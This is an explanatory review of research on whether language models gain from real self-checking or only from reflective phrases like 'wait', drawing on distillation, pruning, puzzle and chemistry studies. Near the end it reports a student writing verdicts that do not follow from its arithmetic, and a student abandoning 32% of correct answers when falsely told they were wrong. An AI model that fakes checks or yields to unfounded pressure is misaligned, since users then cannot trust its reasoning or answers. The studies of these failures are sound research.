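| Qwen, edited to insert checks | 4,953 | 1,384 | 12.08% | 15.62% |
| Qwen, edited to insert checks, with QwQ examples | 4,953 | 1,345 | 12.36% | 15.75% |
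| Qwen, edited to add and correct mistakes | 4,953 | 1,406 | 11.10% | 15.23% |
| Human, detailed account | 50 | 2,679 | 5.51% | 15.23% |
| Human, "But wait..." and other headings | 50 | 2,840 | 5.04% | 13.28% |
| Human, special cases added | 50 | 3,088 | 3.88% | 10.94% |
| Human, steps in order of discovery | 50 | 3,171 | 4.47% | 13.28% |
| Human, edited by Qwen to insert checks | 50 | 2,591 | 7.82% | 17.97% |
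| Human, edited by Qwen with QwQ examples | 50 | 1,367 | 10.03% | 15.62% |
| QwQ traces | 50 | 3,444 | 19.29% | 33.59% |

Inserting checks into Qwen's solutions comes fairly close to adding the phrases alone. The instruction to insert them lengthened the average solution by 170 tokens. If Qwen left the rest of the text unchanged, each check had at most about 57 tokens, enough for the phrase and a sentence or two. Du and colleagues judged the inserted reasoning superficial. Pass@1 rose only slightly, from 11.49% to 12.08% or 12.36%. However, the unedited solutions may already have contained some of the same phrases, because Qwen was originally prompted to include them.

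The human solutions are harder to dismiss as superficial because, after the first revision, they had reflection phrases, real obstacles and changes of approach, and were nearly as long as QwQ's traces. Training on them still gave a pass@1 only about a quarter of that from training on 50 QwQ traces, and adding the headings did not raise it. Phrases and visible stages were evidently not enough here, even with correct mathematics.

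Du and colleagues suggest that the volunteers' styles varied too much for a student to learn from so few examples. The wording may also have been unfamiliar to the student, since Chandra and colleagues found that human solutions become better training data when a model paraphrases them. Qwen's edits had a similar effect. With QwQ examples in the prompt, editing cut the human solutions by more than half, to about the length of Qwen's own, and pass@1 rose most of the way to the level reached with Qwen's own solutions. Qwen probably rewrote much of the original text, despite instructions to preserve it.

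### Why the two teams disagree

The studies differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Lippmann and Yang | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the imitations | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and volunteers |
| 32B student | Instruction-tuned | Base model |
| Training questions | 18,242 | 50 |
| Selection of model traces | First correct one in up to five attempts | All correct ones of suitable length in 1,024 attempts |
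| Average tokens | 2,101 | 1,162 to 1,406 (Qwen), 2,679 to 3,171 (human) |
| Updates during training | About 5,700 | 50 |
| Main mathematics tests | MATH500 and AIME 2024 | Comp-Math-24-25 |
| Standard of success | The untrained student | A 72B mathematics model |

Part of the conflict comes from the standard of success. Du and colleagues judged their students against the 72B model's 11.72% on pass@1. Measured instead from the base model with QwQ traces in its prompt, at 5.38%, the prompted Qwen solutions gave

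(12.26 − 5.38) / (19.29 − 5.38) = 49%

of the improvement from QwQ traces. This is close to the 54% that the templated traces gave the other team's 32B student on MATH500. The same calculation for maj@64 gives only 8%, though. Qwen's solutions seem to have made the student more consistent on problems it already tended to get right, without adding many new ones. Lippmann and Yang report no majority votes, so it is unclear whether their students improved in the same limited way. Their 32B student's jump from 5 to 14 AIME problems suggests that they gained more.

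Teacher strength doesn't clearly explain the difference in results between the two sets of model-written imitations, because GPT-4o without the template scored slightly lower than the untrained 32B student on both mathematics benchmarks. GPT-4o may still have been better than Qwen at following a complicated prompt, since its traces were around 75% longer. That extra length could account for some of the difference. Length cannot explain the poor results with human solutions, because QwQ traces averaging 2,421 tokens, shorter than any unedited human version, gave 19.67%.

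The number of questions probably matters less. Yu and colleagues held the total number of sampled solutions constant and found almost the same results with 500 problems as with 16,000. Du and colleagues found that even 10 problems were enough when QwQ wrote the traces. But keeping every correct answer from 1,024 attempts fills a dataset with solutions to the easiest problems. Taking one trace per question, as the other team did, avoids this.

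The training settings may have put the imitations at a disadvantage. Du and colleagues tried several learning rates, which set the size of each update, on the 50 QwQ traces and used the best one for every dataset. The student trained on QwQ traces scored 19.29% at that rate, 6.52% at a rate ten times higher, and 8.53% at one ten times lower. The two lower scores are below those for Qwen's imitations and not far above those for the human solutions. Human solutions might do considerably better with settings chosen for them, so 4% to 6% is not a reliable estimate of how well a student trained on them can do.

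The choice of student could also matter. A base model has to learn how to answer a question and finish cleanly as well as how to reason, and 50 solutions by several writers are inconsistent examples of how to do this. The scores fit this explanation. The original human solutions and the Qwen solutions edited to correct mistakes both gave 15.23% on maj@64, but pass@1 was half as high with the human ones. The student trained on human solutions could apparently find many of the same answers, but less reliably.

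### Other ways to make long traces

Later work provides a rough substitute for the missing GPT-4o control. Yu and colleagues collected solutions from Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode, in which it answers without first writing a long trace. They used no template, and the solutions averaged 1,337 tokens. Training on the correct ones raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score across tests of general knowledge, science and coding from 23.7 to 34.7, and student models also improved in mathematics. Ordinary solutions can evidently produce large gains. However, Qwen3-4B can also write long reasoning traces, and some habits from those traces may carry over into its shorter answers.

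When the team switched to traces from Qwen3-4B's thinking mode, students trained with the standard loss did better still. Words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" were prominent in these traces, but they were also nearly seven times as long, so the improvement is weak evidence that the words helped.

Prompting for reflection separately has had limited success. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes traces made by prompting an ordinary model for individual actions, including reflection, and joining the results. Students trained on QwQ's traces scored 15% to 50% higher, in relative terms, than students trained on the assembled traces on AIME 2024 and a general knowledge test. Reinforcement learning then significantly improved the QwQ-trained students but not the others. Such prompts are still used. One in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize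 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) requires every solution to include a check around its midpoint and a brief look at an alternative.

BOLT, a method by Pang and colleagues, had more encouraging results, according to the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026). It gives an ordinary instruction-tuned model a few long examples, has the model write its own traces, and uses those traces as training data. Models with 7 to 70 billion parameters improved on MATH500 and several other tests. But BOLT then adds online training, in which a reward model scores good final answers higher, and this stage may supply much of what the imitated traces lack. Du and colleagues had no such stage when they put QwQ examples in Qwen's prompt.

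Planning the steps first can also produce poor training data. *CoTranslator* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied traces written by a teacher model that is given the answer, which takes less compute than sampling until the teacher gets the answer right. The teacher may then justify the answer instead of deriving it. In one remedy the paper tested, the teacher first drafts a skeleton that gives each step a role, then writes the full solution. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 7.7 on six mathematics benchmarks after training on these solutions. It averaged 21.7 when the teacher was just told to hide that it had the answer, and 27.2 with correct traces that the teacher wrote from the question alone.

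Tang and colleagues closed this gap by training a small reasoning model, the translator, on about 35,700 pairs of traces to make answer-driven solutions resemble traces written without the answer. The student's average rose to 27.5. Without training on the pairs, the translator produced much worse data, which fits the failure of Qwen's prompted edits. Traces written without the answer evidently have qualities that are hard to describe in a prompt but that a model can learn from examples. The experiment does not identify those qualities, and the translator could have learned phrases, structure and better derivations together.

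For human solutions, the useful change seems to be filling in missing steps. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) found in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* that direct fine-tuning on expert solutions made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse. They gave a frozen copy of the student each expert solution and had it write out the reasoning in detail, as if solving the problem unaided. They trained the student on these expansions with a loss that discourages jumps from one known result to the next. With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, pass@128 improved by up to 31%.

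Qwen3, which already wrote long traces, needed a different procedure. When given the expert solution, it corrected itself less often and tended to mention the solution. Mendes and colleagues therefore had the student propose each token without the solution, and replaced the token only if a copy of the student given the solution assigned it too low a probability. Traces made this way kept more of Qwen3's usual self-correction and were better training data for it. They also mentioned the solution less often, so the improvement cannot be attributed to self-correction alone.

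## Training on more or less checking

If checking matters more than phrases such as "wait", training a student model on more or less checking should change how well it reasons. Researchers have tested this by adding whole passages of checking to the training data or removing them. Adding checking usually helped models that did not yet reason at length, while removing some slightly helped models that already did. However, the extra checking did not teach students to correct many more mistakes, and no experiment fully separated its effect from those of trace length and wording.

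### Reflections after a first answer

*First Try Matters* defines reflection without relying on phrases such as "wait". A language model, gpt-oss-120b, marks every line in a trace that states a possible final answer, or candidate. The text between one candidate and the next counts as a reflection. In the 17 × 24 example, the candidates are 398 and 408, and the reflection is the correction between them. Human reviewers checked 426 of the marked candidates and accepted about 94%.

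A reflection is confirmatory if the answer stays the same and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. For all eight models, more than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and usually fewer than 2% were corrective. The models also reflected more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B stated an average of 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH500 but 3.7 on the much harder AIME 2025.

Even if each reflection has only a 2% chance of being corrective, about 8% of traces with four reflections (five candidate answers) would contain a correction. Averaged over five benchmarks, the models' final answers were 1.5 to 3.5 points more accurate than their first ones. Based on the averages in the paper's appendix, reflections used 15% to 41% of the tokens.

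The benefit varied considerably between benchmarks. The table averages it over the eight models.

| Benchmark | Final accuracy minus first-answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.6 points |
| AIME 2025 | 2.1 points |
| AMC | 0.6 points |
| MATH500 | 3.8 points |
| OlympiadBench | 6.0 points |

Weighting every problem equally, instead of every benchmark, gives an average benefit of 4.6 points. Some of this benefit may not come from real correction, because many OlympiadBench answers are expressions, unlike AIME's whole numbers, and the extractor could mark an incomplete expression as the first candidate.

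### What students learn from extra reflections

The researchers then trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on traces with different numbers of reflections. They chose traces in which the correct answer appeared more than six times and made six versions of each, cut off at the first through sixth candidate answers. The teacher model then wrote a final solution from each shortened trace so that the training example did not end abruptly.

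Student models trained on traces cut at the sixth candidate answer did better than those trained on traces cut at the first. The table splits the improvement, averaged over the two students, into better first answers and a larger benefit from later reflections.

| Teacher | Total improvement | Better first answers | Later reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 points | 3.75 points | 0.3 points |
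| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.8 points | 2.65 points | 1.15 points |

With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, students wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per answer, yet almost all the improvement came before the first reflection. The researchers suggest that reflections show the student several ways to solve the same problem. After 17 × 24 = 408, for example, a trace might divide 408 by 24 or multiply 17 by 25 and subtract 17. Neither check changes the answer, but both give the student extra practice in arithmetic. This would explain how seemingly redundant text could still be useful for training.

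This is a hypothesis, because nobody tested whether the same alternative methods would help as much in separate demonstrations. The traces also differed in length. Every dataset contained 28 million tokens, which covered 6,754 problems when traces stopped at the first candidate (about 4,100 tokens each) and 3,405 when they stopped at the sixth (about 8,200 tokens each). Du and colleagues also found that longer traces tended to be better training data, in a comparison that did not vary the number of reflections.

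The definition of reflection in *First Try Matters* also leaves out any checking done before the first answer. In a long problem, a student might calculate 17 × 24 as an intermediate step, get 398, and correct it before stating any final answer. The paper would count that correction as part of the first answer. Students used about the same number of tokens to reach a first answer whichever dataset they had trained on, but some could have spent more of those tokens on checking. The researchers did not count these earlier checks.

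Students might have learned little about correction because most of the added reflections confirmed an answer that was already right. A further experiment tested this on about 6,000 problems, each with two traces from Qwen3-8B, one containing at least one correction and the other only confirmations. The researchers varied the share of problems that used the corrective trace from 0% to 100%. Training on more examples of successful correction did not make students better at correcting wrong answers. After a wrong candidate answer, the probability that the next was right stayed around 5%. Overall accuracy stayed between 25.6% and 27.3% for Llama and between 43.1% and 44.8% for Qwen, with no consistent trend.

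Reinforcement learning produced a similar pattern in two models from the MiroMind-M1 project. Nearly all the improvement came from first answers, whose accuracy rose 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 in the 32-billion-parameter one. The gain from later reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. Reflections still had some value, since stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer lowered its average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%.

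### Teaching the habit before reinforcement learning

Checking in demonstrations might also matter because later reinforcement learning can build on it. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, the number puzzle that Chandra and colleagues also used. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make the target 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

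Qwen's improvement coincided with more verification and backtracking, which were already more common in its answers before training. GPT-4o-mini counted both behaviours, along with setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. It classified answers using examples, such as a line noting that a calculation gives 1, not 22, so an answer could count as containing a check even if it had no reflection phrase.

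To test whether these habits caused the difference, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that used only specified behaviours. They fine-tuned the models on 1,000 of these before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. All five main datasets included backtracking, alone or with other behaviours. After priming, Llama matched or outperformed the unprimed Qwen model. When the priming data contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and reduced the other two.

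Three control datasets help to identify what priming contributed. One had empty reasoning, and another had placeholder tokens of the same length as the full solutions. With either dataset, Llama reached only about 30% to 35%, roughly the same as with no priming. A third contained all four behaviours but only wrong answers, and it worked as well as the dataset with correct answers.

The placeholder result makes it unlikely that Llama improved just because it learned to write more before answering, and the wrong-answer result makes it unlikely that it had memorized good solutions. But neither control separates the act of checking from the phrases that announce it, because the placeholders removed both and the wrong solutions kept both. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if Llama were trained on solutions that say "This approach won't work" and then carry on as before, or on solutions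 that change approach without saying so.

Earlier in training, Qwen would state that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures. This suggests that a model can learn to search and reject results with little reflective language, at least on a puzzle where arithmetic is enough to tell whether an attempt has failed. Qwen may still have needed the earlier verbal stage to learn this.

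Gandhi and colleagues also tried to teach the behaviours through more general text. They took documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and separated those that showed the behaviours from those that hardly did. Qwen2.5-32B rewrote both groups as questions, thoughts and answers, producing 8.3 million tokens of each. Llama then did about as well as Qwen on Countdown when trained on the first group, but improved little when trained on the second. Because the two groups had the same format and size, the comparison controls well for the effect of extra mathematical text. However, the prompt for rewriting the first group asked for the behaviours, which probably added reflection phrases as well.

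### How many mistakes to demonstrate

*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) controlled the amount of backtracking more precisely. A search program wrote solutions to Countdown and Sudoku puzzles with a chosen number of wrong turns, returning after each one to the last valid choice. For Arc-1D, where the task is to find the rule that changes one row of symbols into another, a program tried wrong rules before the right one. The team fine-tuned models on these solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

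| Backtracks per demonstration | Arc-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 38.6% | 11.8% |
| One | 92.1% | 59.4% | 20.8% |
| Two (five for Sudoku) | 89.3% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| Three (ten for Sudoku) | 91.4% | 31.4% | 28.0% |

A smaller Qwen model and a Llama model also did best when trained with no backtracking on Arc-1D and one backtrack on Countdown. On Sudoku, five backtracks were best for both Qwen models and ten for Llama. The exact numbers are uncertain because training was sometimes unstable. The smaller Qwen model solved 28.9% of Sudoku puzzles after training with five backtracks and none after training with one or ten.

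These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reflective text is useful in itself. On Countdown, demonstrations with three backtracks contained more reflective text than those with one, but the model did worse after training on them than after training on demonstrations with none. More backtracking also makes a demonstration longer, so the decline could come from length. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), which trained models from scratch on Countdown and Sudoku, found that backtracking did not always beat several independent attempts. It identifies excessive wordiness and bias towards the search method used in the demonstrations as risks.

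Cai and colleagues also primed models on puzzles paired with solutions to different puzzles. The solutions kept their original wording and backtracks, yet reinforcement learning then improved the models very little. But models primed on their own wrong attempts at the right puzzle usually did about as well as those primed on correct attempts. Whether a check relates to the problem seems to matter more than whether it ends in the right answer.

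### Training reasoning models to reflect less

The student models discussed so far had little or no prior training in long reasoning. Two projects from 2026 started with models that already had this training, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen that DeepSeek-AI had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Both projects shortened the models' outputs and slightly improved their accuracy.

In April 2026, Yuan, He and colleagues turned 3,335 traces into graphs that show which steps depend on which (*Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*). A language model labelled each step as progress or review. The team deleted a review if fewer than two later steps built on it, or if it came in the last tenth of the graph's depth. This cut the average trace from 16.8 reviews to 4.5 and from 6,468 tokens to 4,439, leaving about 11 progress steps.

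The researchers fine-tuned the models on the pruned traces, then trained them to prefer correct answers with fewer reviews, and finally applied reinforcement learning with a length penalty. The last two stages reward brevity directly, so the final scores do not isolate the effect of pruning. Separately, the researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter model 1,000 traces and asked for the answers. It was right 99% of the time with full traces, 94% with pruned ones and 74% with traces cut to the same length as the pruned ones without regard to content. Pruning was much better than crude shortening, but it sometimes removed something useful.

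*Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, from February, left out the fine-tuning stage and penalized reflection phrases during reinforcement learning. Its reward for an attempt is

C × (1 − α₁ s(R) − α₂ s(L)),

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. R is the number of standard deviations by which the phrase count exceeds the average for correct attempts, L is the same measure for length, and s(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The weight α₁ is 0.05 for up to 40 phrases, 0.1 for up to 80 and 0.15 beyond that, and α₂ is whatever remains of 0.2.

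Suppose two correct attempts are of average length and each contain between 41 and 80 reflection phrases. If one count is a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, their rewards are about 0.88 and 0.92 respectively. The difference is small, but over many problems it steadily favours answers with fewer phrases.

The next table gives averages over five mathematical benchmarks. The two projects used different benchmarks and settings, so scores should be compared only within each row.

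| Method | Parameters | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 46.7 | 49.9 | 7,442 | 4,762 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 7 billion | 59.7 | 61.0 | 8,134 | 4,660 |
| *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* | 1.5 billion | 55.4 | 61.2 | 7,558 | 3,331 |
| *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* | 7 billion | 70.5 | 73.2 | 6,464 | 4,056 |

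In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, some scores rose, but the smaller model's AIME 2024 score fell from 30.8% to 26.7%. This may mean that hard problems need some of the reviews that pruning discouraged.

Both papers show average phrase counts only in graphs. After pruning and the later training, "wait", "but", "hmm", "maybe" and "check" all appeared less often on AIME 2024, and "therefore" appeared more often. The phrase penalty also reduced the counts on every benchmark. In one example, the original 7-billion-parameter model used 9,713 tokens and 115 reflection phrases to simplify an infinite sum. The trained model reached the same answer with 1,479 tokens and 8 phrases.

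An experiment with the smaller model in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* compared the two penalties.

| Penalty | Change in accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases and length | +5.8 points | −53.1% |
| Phrases only | +5.6 points | −29.6% |
| Length only | +1.4 points | −58.1% |

The evaluation allowed 16,000 tokens, and the original model averaged more than 12,000 on AIME, so it probably ran out of space on some problems. Shorter answers would avoid those failures, but they do not seem to explain all of the improvement, because the length penalty shortened answers most and raised accuracy least. The comparison is imperfect because the two penalties had different weights, but discouraging the phrases apparently changed something besides length.

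These findings need not conflict with the benefit that *First Try Matters* found from extra reflections. Its student models followed instructions but had not yet learned long reasoning, whereas the models in the 2026 work had already learned it and often rechecked the same result. Checking could help a model that seldom does it but become wasteful when it is constant.

### Removing the checks or the words around them

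Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (*Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*, 2025) tried to separate the content of a check from its wording. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide existing traces into logical steps and connecting remarks, such as "Now I need to check". They then removed different parts and fine-tuned two models on the pruned traces, both of which DeepSeek-AI had already trained on reasoning traces.

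| Removed from the traces | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.7 | 57.0 |
| All verification steps | 62.9 | 63.0 |
| All derivation steps | 38.1 | 41.5 |
| Only the connecting remarks within checks | 31.8 | 30.4 |

The last row is hard to believe at face value because Llama's scores changed so unevenly. They fell from 65.0 to 2.5 on AMC and from 80.4 to 32.0 on grade-school problems, but stayed at about 81 on MATH500 and rose from 25.0 to 28.3 on the much harder AIME. A general loss of reasoning would not produce this pattern. The row would also mean that students benefit from losing their checks but do much worse if they lose the words around them, which would contradict the small effects of deleting phrases in the earlier experiments. The student may have stopped giving answers in the expected format on some tests, or the scoring may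 have failed.

The improvement from removing verification steps is more plausible, but the resulting model may be no better than the original. After fine-tuning on intact traces, the Qwen student scored 60.0 on AMC and 82.8 on MATH500. Removing the checks raised these scores to 72.5 and 86.0, but Yuan and colleagues report 81.0 and 89.2 for the same model before any further training. Test settings differ between the papers, but fine-tuning probably made this model worse, though less so when the traces had no checks. The students' answers became only 6% to 10% shorter, so shorter answers are unlikely to be the main reason for the higher scores.

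The way a study identifies checks affects what its result can show about phrases. Yuan and colleagues split traces at expressions such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Let me double-check", and at ordinary words like "So" and "Then", then had a language model label the pieces. Human reviewers who checked 100 steps mostly agreed with the labels. But a recalculation in the middle of a piece, with no such expression to introduce it, could stay attached to the step before it and not be pruned, while one that began with "Wait" would be separated and treated as a review. The pruned data may therefore teach a student model to use fewer phrases that announce checks, as well as to check less.

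The problem is more serious for *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, which counts 13 expressions and their variants, including "but", "however" and "check". A model can avoid the penalty by dropping a pointless check or by recomputing 17 × 4 without writing "wait", and it gets the same reward in both cases. Counting candidate answers before and after training, with the extractor from *First Try Matters*, would help show which the model had learned. Neither of the 2026 papers reports such a count.

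## Tests on puzzles, planning and chemistry, where steps can be verified

In competition mathematics, even a careful reader may struggle to tell a real check from text that only looks like one. This is easier with puzzles, mazes and chemical reactions, because a program can compare the steps, or at least the final answer, with a known standard. Researchers have used such tasks to test whether student models learn to check their work or only to imitate the wording of a check.

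### Checks that use their evidence

Suppose a model has written 17 × 24 = 398 and continues, "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, not 58, so the total is 408." Its conclusion depends on the calculation, because it would have kept 398 if the result had been 58. Another model might write, "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, which matches, so 398 is right." If it writes "which matches" whatever result it gets, the sentence only looks like a check.

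Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, worked out how good a check must be to help. They trained models with 1 to 16 million parameters on multiplication and Sudoku, without natural language. To compute 17 × 24, a model starts from 17 × 24 + 0 and removes one digit of 24 at a time, going to 17 × 20 + 68 and then to 17 × 0 + 408. It labels each step correct (✓) or wrong (×). If it writes 17 × 20 + 58 and labels that step wrong, software discards the step and the model tries again.

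Let μ be the probability that a proposed step is right, e₋ the probability of rejecting a right step, and e₊ the probability of accepting a wrong one. With unlimited retries, an accepted step is right with probability

μ(1 − e₋) / (μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊).

This exceeds μ exactly when e₋ + e₊ < 1. A model that rejects half of all steps, right or wrong, has e₋ + e₊ = 1 and gains no accuracy. Even a mediocre checker that rejects 10% of right steps and accepts 50% of wrong ones raises the accuracy of a step from 70% to 81%, and the chance of getting five steps right from 17% to 34%.

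Learning to label steps also helped the models produce better steps. Reinforcement learning then made the models reflect more often but did not reliably reduce their labelling errors. The study cannot show whether a word such as "wait" triggers a second attempt, because the software forces one after every ×.

### A search written out as demonstrations

Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, studied nine kinds of puzzle from a public competition. Entrants had to fine-tune Nemotron-3-Nano, a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model. Patel wrote programs to solve the puzzles, turned the programs' steps into reasoning traces, and trained the model on those traces.

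| Task | Solved by the program | Solved by the student |
|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals, unit conversion, falling objects, substitution ciphers | 100% | 99% to 100% |
| Finding the logical rule that changes one 8-bit string into another | 98.9% | 67.8% |
| Equations with an unknown operation, seen in the examples | 95.1% | 83% |
| The same, with an operation not in the examples | 20.6% | 18% |
| Cryptarithms, operation seen in the examples | 71% | 1% to 7% |
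| Cryptarithms, operation not in the examples | 59% | 2% |

In these cryptarithms, symbols stand for digits, and the solver must also work out what each operator means and whether to read the numbers backwards. No single column is enough to determine a digit, so the program guesses, tests the guess against every equation, and backtracks if any equation fails. Patel tried eleven ways of writing this search as a trace. None got the student above 7% on the easier kind of cryptarithm, and neither did reinforcement learning or training on the student's own correct attempts.

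The student usually got the arithmetic right but often drew conclusions that didn't follow from it. In one answer, it needed a digit that gives a number ending in 4 when multiplied by 4. It correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, went through the remaining digits, and concluded that none matched. Patel audited 7,566 lines from 100 answers and found many such cases. In the most common kind of elimination line, the arithmetic was right in all 390 cases, but the conclusion followed from it in only 35%. Depending on the kind of line, the arithmetic was right 97% to 100% of the time and the conclusion 16% to 57%.

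Patel calls this "verdict-as-token". The phrase "none matches" was true every time it appeared in the training traces, so the student could learn to write it without making the comparison. The training loss fell almost to zero and did not reveal the problem. *ChainSearch* (2026) reports a similar problem with an arithmetic puzzle whose traces include explicit backward moves. The model wrote wrong sums and inconsistent states even though its training loss was stable.

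The audit shows that the verdicts were unreliable. Patel makes the stronger claim that the student wrote them regardless of the evidence. To test that, one would compare how often the student rejected a candidate when a digit matched (e₋ in the formula above) with how often it did so when none matched (1 − e₊). One of the eleven designs restated the evidence next to each verdict and scored no better.

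A further experiment suggests that the search is the main obstacle. When Patel revealed half of the symbol-to-digit key in each puzzle, a newly trained student solved 2 of 42. When Patel revealed the whole key, so the student could calculate the answer without searching, it solved 24. The whole key also leaves only one possible answer for the quarter or so of puzzles that otherwise have several, but that explains only part of such a large increase.

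The winning team avoided most of the search by having its student memorize 4,205 patterns of repeated symbols, along with the digits that could produce them, and then test those candidates against the other equations. The team scored 0.92 on the competition's hidden test, compared with 0.86 for Patel's best entry. A model can apparently learn to run short checks on a limited list of candidates, even if it can't learn to do a long search.

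### Authored traces and the model's own

On the 8-bit puzzles, student models trained on Patel's authored traces solved about 5% to 6%, compared with 8% for the untrained model. The traces copied the bits and applied the rule correctly, but gave the right rule without showing how to find it, because their author already knew the answer.

Patel then let a partly trained model attempt the puzzles, kept its correct answers, and trained it on those. Accuracy rose from 52.6% to 65.6% after one round and 67.8% after two. The share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 18.6% to 0.2%. Patel attributes the improvements to traces whose searches the model could complete within that limit, and whose verdicts came from the search rather than from an author who knew the result. Keeping only correct answers makes sound verdicts more likely, but a trace can contain a false verdict and still reach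 the correct answer.

Wording may also explain some of the difference. Certain authored traces began with "Bit" or "Group", whereas the model usually begins with "I". The trained student could continue such a trace with 92% to 95% fidelity when given its start, but when it answered freely, it never began that way and so never used the procedure it had learned. This agrees with Chandra and colleagues' finding that students learn better from text that resembles their own. It also means that the comparison did not fairly test some of the authored procedures.

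Self-training also started from a model that had already improved from 8% to 52.6%, so it accounted for about 15 of the 60 points gained overall. On cryptarithms, the student so rarely reached a correct answer that there was almost nothing to train on.

### Conflict and repair in logic problems

Dixit, Liang and Telang (2026), in *Project Aletheia*, tried to teach repair directly. Solving each of their problems means finding true or false values that satisfy a list of constraints. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote traces in which it proposes a value, tests the constraints, prints a conflict marker when one fails, and undoes the choice. A program confirmed the final answer in 496 of 500 traces but did not check the steps before it.

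Dixit and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the full traces and another on the same traces without the conflict passages. On 40 new problems, the first model detected a conflict and revised its answer in two cases, and the second in none. If both models were equally likely to do this, both cases would still come from the first about one time in four. The team does not report how many problems either model solved.

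The comparison also favours the first student, because an answer counted only if it contained the conflict marker. The second student had never seen the marker in training, and a correction without it would have scored zero. The second student's traces may also have still contained repairs. The paper's pseudocode deletes the text from the marker up to the new proposal but leaves the failed proposal before it. If the traces were edited this way, the second student still trained on errors followed by different values, and the edit was closer to deleting a reflection phrase than to deleting a check.

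The answer the paper presents as representative shows how hard it is to judge a repair by its form. The model sets x₃ to false because the first constraint requires it, then says the second constraint is violated and changes x₃ to true, which breaks the first constraint. The model has assigned no other variable, so either the second constraint requires x₃ to be true and the problem has no solution, or the second constraint was not violated.

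### Reconsidering a chemical reaction

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (October 2026), Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues asked student models to predict the main product of a reaction, and a program compared each prediction with the product on record. The teacher, Kimi K3, wrote 40,000 traces with access to the recorded products. Training on these traces raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 5,000 test reactions from 1.2% to 31.0%. Training on its own correct answers raised it to 38.9%, and a final stage that taught it to prefer correct answers over wrong ones raised it to 42.8%.

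Before running any interventions, the team fixed a list of phrases to count: reversals ("wait", "hold on", "actually"), revisions ("let me reconsider", "instead") and alternatives ("alternatively", "could also be"). Before training, every trace from the student, Qwen3-8B, contained at least one of these phrases, averaging 11.9 per 1,000 tokens. Only 11% of the teacher's traces contained any, perhaps because the teacher knew the answer or because the prompt asked for a short, structured explanation. After training on the teacher's traces, the student used the phrases in 13% of its own, at a rate of 0.27 per 1,000 tokens.

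Accuracy rose by 30 points while reflection phrases nearly disappeared. Trained on the same teacher traces, the larger Qwen3.8-27B went from 26.3% to 79.0%, while the teacher itself scored 57.4% when it could not see the product. Students can evidently learn a great deal from traces with few reflection phrases. However, much of the gain probably came from chemical knowledge and shorter answers, and the team did not train a comparable student on traces that reconsider more often.

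The researchers then tried to make the smaller student reconsider its answers. They compared the first three instructions below with an ordinary new attempt, and the last two with a neutral request to review the answer. They gave the feedback whether or not the answer was correct.

| Instruction or feedback | After teacher traces | After self-training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
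| Commit to the first well-supported answer | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Consider alternatives | +0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Think more | −0.9 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| "Your answer is incorrect" | −3.7 | −4.1 | −9.2 |
| "Your answer is correct" | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

*Changes in accuracy, in percentage points.*

Asking the student for alternatives made the phrases 2.4 times as frequent after the first stage but did not noticeably improve accuracy. It also did not make the student change its proposals more often. Aneesh and colleagues tracked the molecules written in each trace and found that, after the first stage, 8.0% of ordinary traces moved from one molecule to a different one, compared with 7.8% when the prompt asked for alternatives.

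After the final stage, the student abandoned 32% of its correct answers and repaired 6% of its wrong ones when told that it was wrong. When asked neutrally to review its answers, it abandoned only 4% of the correct ones. This is a harsh test, because the feedback contained no evidence and the student could see its previous answer but not its earlier reasoning. Still, the result shows that a student can revise in response to a claim without checking whether the claim is true.

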